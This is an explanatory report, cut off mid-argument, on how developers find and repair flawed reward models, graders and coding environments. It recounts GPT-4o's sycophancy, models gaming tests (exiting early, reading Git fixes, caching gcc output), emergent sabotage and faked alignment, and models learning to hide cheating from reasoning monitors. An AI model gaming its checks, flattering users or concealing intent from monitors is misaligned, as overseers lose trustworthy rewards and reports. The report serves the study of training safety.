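Gao and colleagues measured how far a model can be optimized against a reward model before its answers get worse. Having people rate every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead. The large model labeled the comparisons used to train smaller reward models, and later provided the "true" reward for the answers those smaller models selected.

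They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's. Its square root is d. In the simplest kind of optimization, called best-of-n sampling, the starting model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The true reward then follows the formula

d(α − βd)

where α sets how fast the true reward rises at first and β how strongly the reward model's errors pull it back. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true reward peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and is back to zero when d = 10. At that point the selected answers are no better than the starting model's ordinary ones, although the reward model scores them much higher.

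Those values of α and β are only illustrative. Gao and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling with up to 60,000 answers per prompt, which corresponds to d of about 3.2. Reaching d = 5 would require about 200 billion answers per prompt. They chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further and follows a different formula, d(α − β log d), with its own values of α and β. This formula also rises to a peak and then falls.

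The peak comes at a certain distance from the starting model, however long the run takes to get there. In the reinforcement learning runs, the distance d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If a run takes five days to reach the peak, the same run on hardware five times as fast takes one day, and a weekly revision comes six days after the peak instead of two. A developer that does little training between revisions can keep the same reward model for much longer.

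*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrected flawed reward functions in simulations of traffic control, blood-sugar monitoring and a pandemic, then trained new policies on the corrected versions. All three repairs worked for the new policies, but in the blood-sugar simulation, the policy got worse when it was trained for many more steps than the researchers had used while making the repair.

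A developer might hope to delay revisions by collecting far more comparisons at the start. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that this helps surprisingly little. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence the developer allows, the achievable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

Once K exceeds log M, further optimization stops helping and may do harm. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore only doubles the useful amount of optimization and raises the achievable gain by about 41%. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak reward fitted this pattern closely, though for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fitted almost as well.

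The theory assumes that the developer chooses which answers to compare without knowing how good they are. It doesn't cover the comparisons a developer collects to refit the reward model, which use answers from a policy that has already improved. So it shows the limits of a large first batch, but it isn't evidence against collecting a second one later.

### How often developers have revised them

Anthropic updated its reward models and policies about once a week in the 2022 work. Bai and colleagues combined the new comparisons with the old ones, then trained new reward models and policies instead of continuing with the previous ones. They also gave crowdworkers several versions at once, because a heavily trained policy tends to give similar answers every time, which would have made the comparisons less varied.

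To check that the benefit came from fresh comparisons rather than from having more of them, they trained two policies on equal amounts of data. One used about 44,000 comparisons, mostly of answers from early models. The other used an even mix of those comparisons, comparisons of answers that an early reward model had selected, and comparisons of answers from the regularly updated policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

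However, newer comparisons became harder to learn from, because the difference between two good answers is more subtle. Anthropic's final reward model agreed with people on 74% of the early comparisons but only 67% of those from the updated policies.

Meta also collected comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches, but trained only five versions of the chat model with RLHF. Meta considered it important to collect comparisons from the latest version before training the next, because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" without them.

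Meta trained the third version only on answers from the second, which made it worse at writing rhyming poems. For later versions, Meta included the best answers from all earlier versions, which largely solved the problem.

More recent figures mostly show how often developers release new versions of a model. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in the year after its launch in May 2024, about one every ten weeks. Each involved new training, but OpenAI didn't say how many changed the reward.

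Cursor, which makes a code editor, releases new versions far more often because it trains on live use. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and Cursor reported needing 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described a similar system for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, and said the company could ship an improved version "as often as every five hours". Daily Dose of Data Science dates that description to March 2026.

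In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) from people's work with the current version. It turns their reactions into rewards, adjusts the model and releases the new version if tests show no significant regression. Because the cycle is short, nearly all the data comes from the version in training, so Cursor avoids scoring the model on behavior it has already moved away from. In a comparison among users of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits survived in people's code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

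| System | What the developer renewed | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | Reward models and policies | About a week |
| Llama 2, 2023 | Comparisons | A week |
| Llama 2, 2023 | Chat model | About three weekly batches |
| GPT-4o, 2024–25 | Released model | About ten weeks |
| Cursor Tab | Released model and its training data | 1.5–2 hours |
| Cursor Composer, 2026 | Released model | As little as five hours |

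A new version of Composer is trained on fresh data every five hours, but the rules for turning that data into rewards stay the same until an engineer changes them. Jackson and colleagues describe two occasions when a change was necessary.

Composer works by calling tools, such as those for reading a file or running a command. Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make one when it was likely to fail at a task, which let it avoid a bad score. Cursor then began counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. When monitoring showed that Composer was making fewer edits, Cursor changed the reward again. Cursor didn't report how long either problem lasted.

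Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live use, because people trying to get work done will object. This is convincing for a coding agent that stops editing code, but less convincing when the flaw pleases users. They also expect feedback to arrive more slowly as agents take on longer tasks. Users now typically respond to an edit within an hour, but they may check on a background task only every few hours or less often.

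### Experiments with repeated refitting

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict what refitting should achieve. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a newly fitted reward model for each, the final true reward should be higher by

β × d × log k

Going from one stage to two adds as much benefit as going from eight to sixteen, so the first few revisions bring most of it. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same across stages and that the distances add up. It also applies only to errors that grow as the policy moves away. Refitting doesn't help with ordinary noise in the scores, which at any distance makes some answers look better than they are.

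Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated refitting directly. They ran four rounds, each with comparisons on 1,000 prompts, and again used a larger reward model in place of people. They varied which comparisons to use, how to combine the reward models from different rounds, and where to start the policy in each round.

| Choice | Options | Result |
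|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Latest round only, a sample from all rounds, or everything | Using everything worked best |
| Reward model | Latest only, the average or lowest score from all of them, or one model with averaged parameters | Little difference with small reward models |
| Starting policy | The original model, the previous round's policy, or a blend | The original was most reliable, and the previous policy did worst |

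The gap between the reward model's scores and the true reward narrowed with each round. Improvement slowed after the third round, roughly consistent with Gao and colleagues' logarithm, and a small gap remained after the fourth. Larger reward models improved the results, especially for methods that combined scores from several models.

The choice of starting policy matters most for correcting a flaw late. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, it exploited the reward model again in the second round. Its average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, although the reward model kept getting new comparisons. Blending the policy with its earlier starting point helped on average but didn't fix the worst runs. Restarting from the original model avoided the problem but required repeating the training.

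These models were very small. The policy had 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and the reward models had 70 or 160 million, so the exact number of useful rounds may not carry over to commercial systems. There is some other evidence for keeping old comparisons. In a two-round experiment, *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) found that a reward model got slightly worse when it was updated only on new comparisons, though the policy was harmed less.

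Refitting also needs judgments from outside the system, because a scoring model's own labels can't reveal its errors. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, the scoring model was refitted on its own labels of the image generator's latest output. Its agreement with an outside panel recovered to 0.50 after the first refit but only to 0.19 after the fourth, and fell again within each round.

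The same difficulty arises for methods that update the reward model very often. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes updating it at every training step. The method uses the reward model's own scores to sort the policy's newest answers into good and bad, and leaves out the ambiguous ones, so it has no obvious way to correct errors the reward model is confident about. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also avoids collecting new labels, by adjusting the reward model for the change in the policy's answers. This addresses the shift, but people still haven't judged the new answers.

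*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a further risk. The developer refits the reward model on answers the policy writes, so the policy influences its own future scores. Alignment collapse occurs when the policy concentrates on poor answers that the reward model overrates, and refitting on those answers reinforces the error. In the paper's small experiments, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. The proposed remedy adds a penalty to the policy's training that accounts for how its answers would shift the reward model at the next refit. The penalty worked in simple simulations and with a language model of about a billion parameters.

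Another approach leaves the reward model unchanged and adds penalties for its known weaknesses. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), a second AI model read a sample of the policy's answers every five steps while training continued. It looked for undesirable habits that the reward model seemed to favor, and could add one new penalty each time. A third model then checked every answer for the listed habits and took half a point off the reward for each one it found.

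They tried this on counseling conversations and short stories. With the reward model alone, the policy's score on a separate counseling test peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, even as the reward kept rising. With the penalties, the score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. Without the penalties, about 60% of counseling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

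Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the habits they had discovered, but reward hacking still occurred, and the penalties still improved the results. Wolf and colleagues also found that refitting reduces the problem without removing it. The penalties are limited too, because they are added only after a habit has started to spread. Replies beginning with "Okay", for example, became more common as fast as in the untreated run until a penalty covered them.

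### GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning excessively flattering and agreeable. The model also endorsed users' doubts, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates, which show how long the correction took in a product that 500 million people used each week.

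| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished releasing it |
| Sunday 27 April | Recognized the problem, and changed the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | Published its explanation, with longer-term improvements still under way |

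OpenAI reduced much of the harm within hours by changing the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. It had restored the previous model about four days after the update reached everyone. Neither measure corrected the reward. OpenAI could act quickly because it still had an earlier model that behaved better.

The flaw in the reward was harder to isolate. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favor agreeable answers. This and other changes had each looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Removing only one of them might therefore not have been enough.

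In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it was revising how it collected feedback and used it in training, to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Neither account gives a completion date for that work. The four days are therefore the time OpenAI took to withdraw the model, and the time needed to repair the reward is unknown.

OpenAI could have caught the problem before release. Some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but its launch checks included no test for sycophancy, and a trial with a small number of users went well. That trial was a poor way to detect the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped cause it. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add a sycophancy test and to treat such behavior as a reason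 to block a launch.

### The goblins, November 2025 to April 2026

OpenAI took much longer to trace a less harmful flaw. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures increasingly often, usually as metaphors. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar, and a safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked colleagues to include them in a check of the model's verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

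Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found the first real clue. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" personality accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Mentions per response were nearly 80 times as frequent with this personality as in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. OpenAI had applied this reward only to the Nerdy personality, but as creature words became more common in that personality's answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the personality.

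The habit could also pass from one round of training to the next. OpenAI reused some of the model's answers as examples for later training, and those answers mentioned goblins. When it searched the examples used for GPT-5.5, it found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Removing the reward would not have removed these examples.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after it first measured the increase. It also removed the faulty reward and filtered training data containing the creature words. Part of the delay occurred because the habit had seemed too trivial to pursue, so the case doesn't show how fast OpenAI can trace a flaw it considers dangerous. On the other hand, "goblin" is easy to count, while a flaw such as a tendency to overstate confidence couldn't be found by searching for a single word.

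By the time OpenAI found the cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training. Employees who tested it in Codex noticed the creatures immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, the instruction told the model never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". GPT-5.5 came out with that instruction in late April, more than five months after the first check. The corrected reward and filtered data could help only models that OpenAI trained afterwards.

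## How developers repair training environments and graders

OpenAI's goblins came from a learned reward, which nobody can read line by line. Many training environments use a simpler grader, often a program that runs tests on the model's work. Developers can inspect and correct such a grader much as a software maker corrects a program, but they then have to deal with a model that may already have learned from the faulty version.

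### A coding task and its tests

Suppose the instructions ask a model to write a function that checks whether one list of numbers contains another as an unbroken run. The model works in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer where it can edit files and run commands. When it finishes, the grader runs three tests that the model hasn't seen. The tests below come from an example in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), though in that example the model could read them.

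| Longer list | Shorter list | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 3, 5, 7 | 3, 7 | no |
| 2, 4, 3, 5, 7 | 4, 3 | yes |
| 2, 4, 3, 5, 7 | 1, 6 | no |

The score is 1 if the function gets all three right and 0 otherwise.

These tests catch the natural mistake of checking only whether each number appears somewhere in the longer list. A function that does this would wrongly return yes on the first test, because both 3 and 7 are there. But a function that returns yes whenever the shorter list starts with 4 passes all three tests, although it is useless for almost anything else. A function that exits the program as soon as the grader calls it can also get full marks if the grader counts any program that ends without an error as a pass.

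Models do write such solutions. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined answers that had passed their tests and then gone into a coding model's training data. One answer recognized the random numbers that the tests would use and looked up the results in a table. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes a model trained to work in teams of up to nine agents, reports a task to write a database server in Rust. The submitted Rust program only started a server written in Python.

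Many coding environments reuse real bugs. The developer takes an open-source project as it was before its programmers fixed a bug, asks the model to fix it, and grades the result with the tests from the original fix. This provides many tasks, but the answer to each one already exists somewhere. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a model that was asked to fix a bug in the testing tool pytest. The model installed a newer release of pytest and read the fix there.

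Tests can also reject correct work. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, that told agents to use the name of an app's folder as a fallback. Two agents did so and reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". In training, a test like this would penalize a model for following the instructions.

### Noticing a flaw and confirming it

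Developers usually notice a flaw when they see a pattern across many attempts. In one Avalon-M1 environment, the task was to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for running programs in browsers. Of 225 sessions, 53 ended with the same score, 28.74. A program could get that score by printing "error" for every input, because most of the tests expected an error.

The Avalon-M1 team searched its training records for repeated scores, attempts to read the grader's files, and downloads from code-hosting sites. It also reconstructed the three best solutions in each environment to see what they did. It ran these audits every one to three days, and each covered 10,000 to 100,000 sessions. By the T/2 formula, a hack that starts at a random moment continues for half a day to a day and a half on average before the next audit begins.

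Xiaomi also looks for flaws before training. A coding agent attempts each task four times, and a second agent compares its own assessment of the four answers with the scores they received. The tests may be too weak if the second agent considers a passing answer wrong, or too strict if it considers a failing answer right. Anthropic has used AI to summarize records too large for people to read. The company reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts this way, according to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on its report on Claude Mythos Preview.

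A solution that seems to exploit the tests may be correct. Rajan asked an AI model to write wrong solutions that would pass the tests for 49 tasks, and it seemed to succeed on 14. But on three of those, the only passing solutions were the correct fix. This mistake was more common when the attacking model couldn't see any of the correct fix. In three runs with a stronger model, 28 of the 91 passing solutions matched the correct one. A developer who didn't check the passing solutions might have discarded good tasks or written new tests to block correct answers.

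Human reviewers also reject many warnings. Dan and colleagues had engineers check 200 tasks that automated audits had flagged, and the engineers found no real problem in 45.

### Fixing the test or dropping the task

For the list function, a developer could add tests with other numbers and make the grader require a result from every test. A good repair test should accept the known correct solution and reject the exploit, and the developer can check this by running it on both.

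Skipping that check can make the grader worse. Rajan had an AI model write repair tests for weak tasks, and 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result rejected the correct solution. In one run, another AI model judged seven of eight tasks repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. When Rajan later kept only tests that passed both checks, the method produced a working test for 290 of 324 wrong fixes found in one training set.

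Dan and colleagues were more willing to drop tasks. Their engineers didn't rewrite instructions to match a wrong test, and they almost never wrote new tests. If a task's instructions left out something the tests required, the engineers added it. A second engineer, who hadn't seen the original task or its solution, then had to solve the revised task from the instructions alone. The team repaired 391 of the benchmark's 731 tasks and discarded 89. Dropping a task is safer when nobody can write a fair test for it, but if the task is dropped from a training set, the model can't learn from it.

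Even this careful process missed flaws. Rajan attacked 100 of the repaired benchmark's tasks and found that 23 still accepted a wrong solution. One task required a security option to block dangerous arguments, but a solution passed by blocking only the two arguments that appeared in the tests. Rajan's attacker could read the tests in one of its two attempts at each task. Models in training usually can't, so 23% may overstate how often a model would find such a solution by itself.

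A stricter grader may also reject honest work. The Avalon-M1 team found that some of its safeguards blocked legitimate programs, and that a grader could malfunction and return a zero. In training, that zero counts as evidence that the model did badly. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) tested an automated method in which one AI model attacks a grader while the system repairs it, over several rounds. Rajan reports that this reduced successful attacks by a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, from 69.9% to 12.1% on one group of tasks. The share of tasks that models solved honestly stayed within about two percentage points of its earlier level. However, an attack that works 12% of the time can still earn many rewards over a long training run.

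### Looking for the same flaw elsewhere

Environments often share code or follow the same design, so a flaw in one is a reason to check the others. The most widespread problem in Avalon-M1's environments was that 60 of them revealed part of the answer, for example by listing the hidden tests' names in an error message. The team merged 305 fixes into 114 environment repositories during the run and changed the software the environments shared.

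The history of a software project is another common source of leaks. Developers store code with Git, a system that records every change, so a copy of the project may include the fix that developers made later. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes a model that used Git to retrieve the fix for a task and copied it. In other tasks, the model found the missing code in a folder left over from building the program. The team deleted those copies and the Git history that contained the fixes. They also restored protected test files so that the model's changes to them couldn't affect the score.

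A model that loses one source of answers may use another. After the Avalon-M1 team removed later changes from the project history in one set of tasks, the model downloaded the project or its fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions had an average score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. Some tasks need to download other software, so the team couldn't disconnect every sandbox from the internet. It built a filter that could allow some addresses and block others, including those hosting copies of the project under different names.

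In another environment, the task was to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code. The sandbox contained the test programs and gcc, an existing C compiler. One agent ran gcc on the test programs and stored the results in a table. The grader was supposed to catch this by changing the names and spacing in the programs, but the agent's table ignored both. The agent scored 1,247, while the best honest solution scored 289. Larger changes to the programs made the table fail 98.6% of the time. Generating new programs for each attempt fixes the problem completely, because stored answers are then useless.

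Before training, Xiaomi had an agent look for ways to cheat, blocked the ones it found, and ran the agent again until it could find no more. The repeated rounds kept revealing new weaknesses. Xiaomi also continued auditing during training, because the model being trained may discover something the agent missed.

### Why the model may keep cheating

Xiaomi's training method shows why repairing a grader may not undo what the model has already learned. The model attempts a task 16 times, and training subtracts the average score from each attempt's score. This makes the kinds of attempts that scored above average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

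Suppose two attempts solve the task honestly, four cheat and ten fail. The table shows the result for each kind of attempt, leaving out Xiaomi's further adjustments.

| | Faulty grader | Repaired grader | Repaired grader, all 16 cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Honest solution | +0.625 | +0.875 | none |
| Cheating attempt | +0.625 | −0.125 | 0 |
| Honest failure | −0.375 | −0.125 | none |

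With the faulty grader, training reinforces cheating as strongly as honest work. The repaired grader discourages cheating, but only because some attempts still succeed honestly. If the model cheats every time, all 16 attempts score zero and training doesn't push it toward any other behavior. The repair also has no effect on tasks where a similar exploit still works.

A developer can respond to cheating in three ways. If few attempts were cheating, continuing with the repaired grader may be enough. If the habit has become common, the developer can return to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved earlier in training, from before it appeared. This removes the habit but also discards everything useful the model learned afterwards. The third option is to train the habit out. Xiaomi took examples of its model cheating, had the model explain what was wrong with its reasoning and continue properly,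 and added the corrected examples to an earlier stage of training. Xiaomi says this improved the model's behavior but doesn't give a separate figure for the effect.

Xiaomi also gives a zero to any attempt that its grading agent confirms as cheating. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% throughout its final training run. The true share could be higher, because the figure excludes cheating the agent didn't catch.

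Some released models still cheat often. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. This difference can't be attributed to better environments alone, because the companies' models and training differ in many other ways.

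### How cheating spread to other misconduct

A model that learns to cheat on coding tasks may also start to misbehave elsewhere. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*. They told a model about ways to cheat, then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic had used for its production models and knew to be vulnerable. One exploit was to end the program before the tests could fail.

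As the model learned to cheat, it began to do harmful things that the training had never rewarded. It cooperated with imaginary attackers, and it sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims while privately reasoning about different ones. When researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. They had deliberately told the model about the exploits, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary training. But it gives developers a reason to treat even a minor-looking exploit as a risk to the model's wider behavior, as well as to its code.

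Standard safety training with human feedback made the model behave well in ordinary conversations, but the model still misbehaved when working as an agent. Three other remedies were effective: preventing the cheating, using more varied situations in safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable.

This last method, called inoculation prompting, gives the model instructions that permit cheating. According to the researchers, a model normally learns to associate cheating with being a bad actor in general, but if cheating is permitted, it can learn to cheat without drawing that wider conclusion. One such prompt in *Shallow Beliefs* tells the model that hacking helps developers test their environments and is therefore "considered helpful, aligned behavior in this case".

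*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested a version of the method on two small models. Both used the loophole in nearly every attempt while the added instruction was present, and almost never after the researchers removed it. The test covered one loophole in a simple arithmetic task, so it is limited evidence about larger systems. *Shallow Beliefs* found that another possible remedy, training on specially written documents, did not prevent the wider misbehavior.

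Inoculation doesn't repair the grader. The model still spends its training cheating instead of learning to solve the task, and the developer has to trust that it won't cheat without the instruction. Inoculation therefore makes most sense as protection against flaws nobody has found yet.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and they sometimes write that they plan to cheat. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes an OpenAI model that found two exploits during training that worked in many coding tasks. It could end the program before all the tests had run, or raise a signal that made the grader skip them. A second model, GPT-4o, checked the records for cheating and caught 95% of the cases when it could read the reasoning, but 60% when it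 could read only the actions.

The researchers then lowered the model's reward whenever the monitor found cheating in its reasoning. At first, the model cheated less and solved more tasks honestly. After more training, it still cheated but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning, which made the monitor much less useful. The developer would have lost a good way to find flaws in the environment.

Google ran into this problem by accident when a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect from a small training run that was not part of any released model. Cheng (2026) quotes the relevant passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

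Over that run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common, while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. A developer who counted only the suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking substantially.

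Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change. Google cites the episode as an example of why it avoids penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning.

Penalties based on a detector's score can reduce cheating. In *hacktrace* (2026), researchers trained a small model with a prompt that allowed cheating, and 82–91% of its passing answers were cheats. Weak penalties didn't work, but large enough ones cut that share to 1–5%. A separate AI judge counted the cheats, so the model hadn't merely learned to fool the detector. But training lasted only 120 steps, and Baker and colleagues also saw good results before their model learned to hide its intentions.

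Anthropic tried to guard against this effect when it built a classifier to flag suspicious behavior in its higher-risk training environments. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic modified the classifier so that training wouldn't reward the model for evading it.

### How many environments have flaws

Published audits have found flaws in between a few percent and most of the tasks they examined. The figures aren't directly comparable because the audits checked for different things. Some of the figures come from benchmarks rather than training sets, but the two often use the same kind of task and test.

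| Audit | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Avalon-M1* | 147 training environments | Fixes in 114 repositories |
| Rajan | 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks | 22.4% accepted a wrong solution, or 57.8% with a stronger attacker |
| Rajan | 16 tasks from the R2E-Gym training set | 2 to 4 accepted a wrong solution |
| Dan and colleagues | 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks | 66% repaired or removed |
| OpenAI | SWE-Bench Pro | About 30% broken |

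If each of Avalon-M1's repositories held one environment, about 78% of its environments needed a fix. Many of those fixes addressed crashes and other faults that a model couldn't exploit. OpenAI estimated how many SWE-Bench Pro tasks were broken, whereas Dan and colleagues counted every task they changed individually. More than half of their repairs were to the grading setup or the sandbox.

Rajan's two figures for the same 49 tasks show that the result also depends on which model attacks the tests. The tests hadn't changed, but a newer model found wrong solutions that passed for more than twice as many tasks. An environment that seemed sound with last year's model may therefore need another audit. The newer model could also see part of the correct fix. When it couldn't, the rate was 32%, which is probably closer to what a model in training could achieve.

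A flawed test harms training only if a model submits a wrong answer that passes it. Rajan ran 873 rewarded answers from one training set alongside the correct fixes to compare them. AI reviewers judged that 6.9% of the answers were wrong, and estimates from different reviews ranged from 6.4% to 10.5%. The rate was 5.4% in a second set and 2.3% in a third. No person checked these judgments, but the rates suggest that even widely used training data regularly contains a small share of rewarded mistakes.

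### How long repairs take

Dan and colleagues give the best figure for the work involved. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours per task. Split equally, that is less than 18 hours each, so a team that size could do the review in about half a working week. The figure doesn't include the automated audits or the earlier rounds of repair, and Dan and colleagues don't state how long the whole project took.

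Repairs that affect many environments can take longer. Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks while it built the new classifier. Most training then resumed, but some environments stayed paused until staff could review them by hand or a better classifier was ready. Anthropic said in a later account of its work on security incidents that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage bad behavior, and that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

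No developer appears to have published figures for typical repair times. The Avalon-M1 team gives the number of its fixes and the interval between audits, but not how long each exploit earned rewards before a fix took effect. Researchers can work out such delays for software from public release dates and scans of users' machines. Training environments mostly run inside the company that owns them, so outsiders can measure the delay only if the developer publishes the dates.

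## Which delays in correcting an AI system its developer controls

Outsiders can tell who could shorten each delay even without published repair dates. The table compares four systems at six stages, from when a flaw is discovered to when its fix takes effect.

| Stage | Browser | Industrial controller | Reward model in training | AI model in public use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found | Maker, researchers or attackers | Maker, researchers or attackers | Developer | Developer, users or outside testers |
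| Diagnosed | Maker | Maker | Developer | Developer |
| Fixed | Maker, sometimes after a supplier | Maker, if it still supports the product | Developer | Developer |
| Tested | Maker | Maker, system supplier and plant owner | Developer | Developer |
| Released | Maker | Maker | Developer | Developer |
| In force | User, by restarting | Plant owner, at a shutdown | Developer, when training resumes | Developer if hosted, otherwise whoever runs the copy |

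The developer controls every stage of correcting a reward model in training. Even Google, which controls most stages of correcting Chrome, depends on users to restart the browser. But a developer can still take months to complete a stage, and nobody can control when a flaw is discovered.

### What the developer can do without asking anyone

An AI developer controls the reward, the training environment and the training run, so it can change the reward without a customer's consent, and any machines it has to restart are its own. The average wait for a software fix is T/2 + 1/β, and during training the developer can bring both terms close to zero. For example, Baldo and colleagues could add a penalty every five steps without stopping the run.

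The developer can also pause, as Anthropic did when it stopped its higher-risk environments for several weeks, but Google can't stop people browsing while it repairs V8. A repaired grader normally stays inside the company, so attackers can't study the repair before it takes effect.

Even a delay of a few days can do a lot of damage, because a model in training gets so much practice. In the Avalon-M1 run, the model could have earned rewards from the same exploit thousands of times between two audits.

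Pausing also leaves expensive hardware idle and may delay a product. A developer that can pause may still decide to continue, as OpenAI did when it released its flattering version of GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts.

If developers can revise a reward this easily, perhaps they don't need a perfect one. They could train on a flawed proxy for a while, see what goes wrong and correct it before the damage grows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) make a formal case for this approach in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, arguing that the incentives given to real systems "need to be plastic and dynamically adjust" as their behavior and the world change.

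### When frequent revision prevents harm

In the paper's model, a person cares about several features of the world, but the machine's objective can include only some of them. The machine keeps increasing its objective as far as it can, and because resources are limited, it eventually has to lower one feature to raise another.

One of their examples is a service that recommends videos or posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four numbers can add up to no more than 100 in the model. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because the other two are harder to measure.

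Suppose the service starts with little revenue or engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being, and the machine gives up diversity and well-being for equal gains in revenue and engagement.

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
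| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises all the way, while the true value rises and then falls. The final loss is fairly small here because diversity and well-being stop at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be as large as one likes if two conditions hold:

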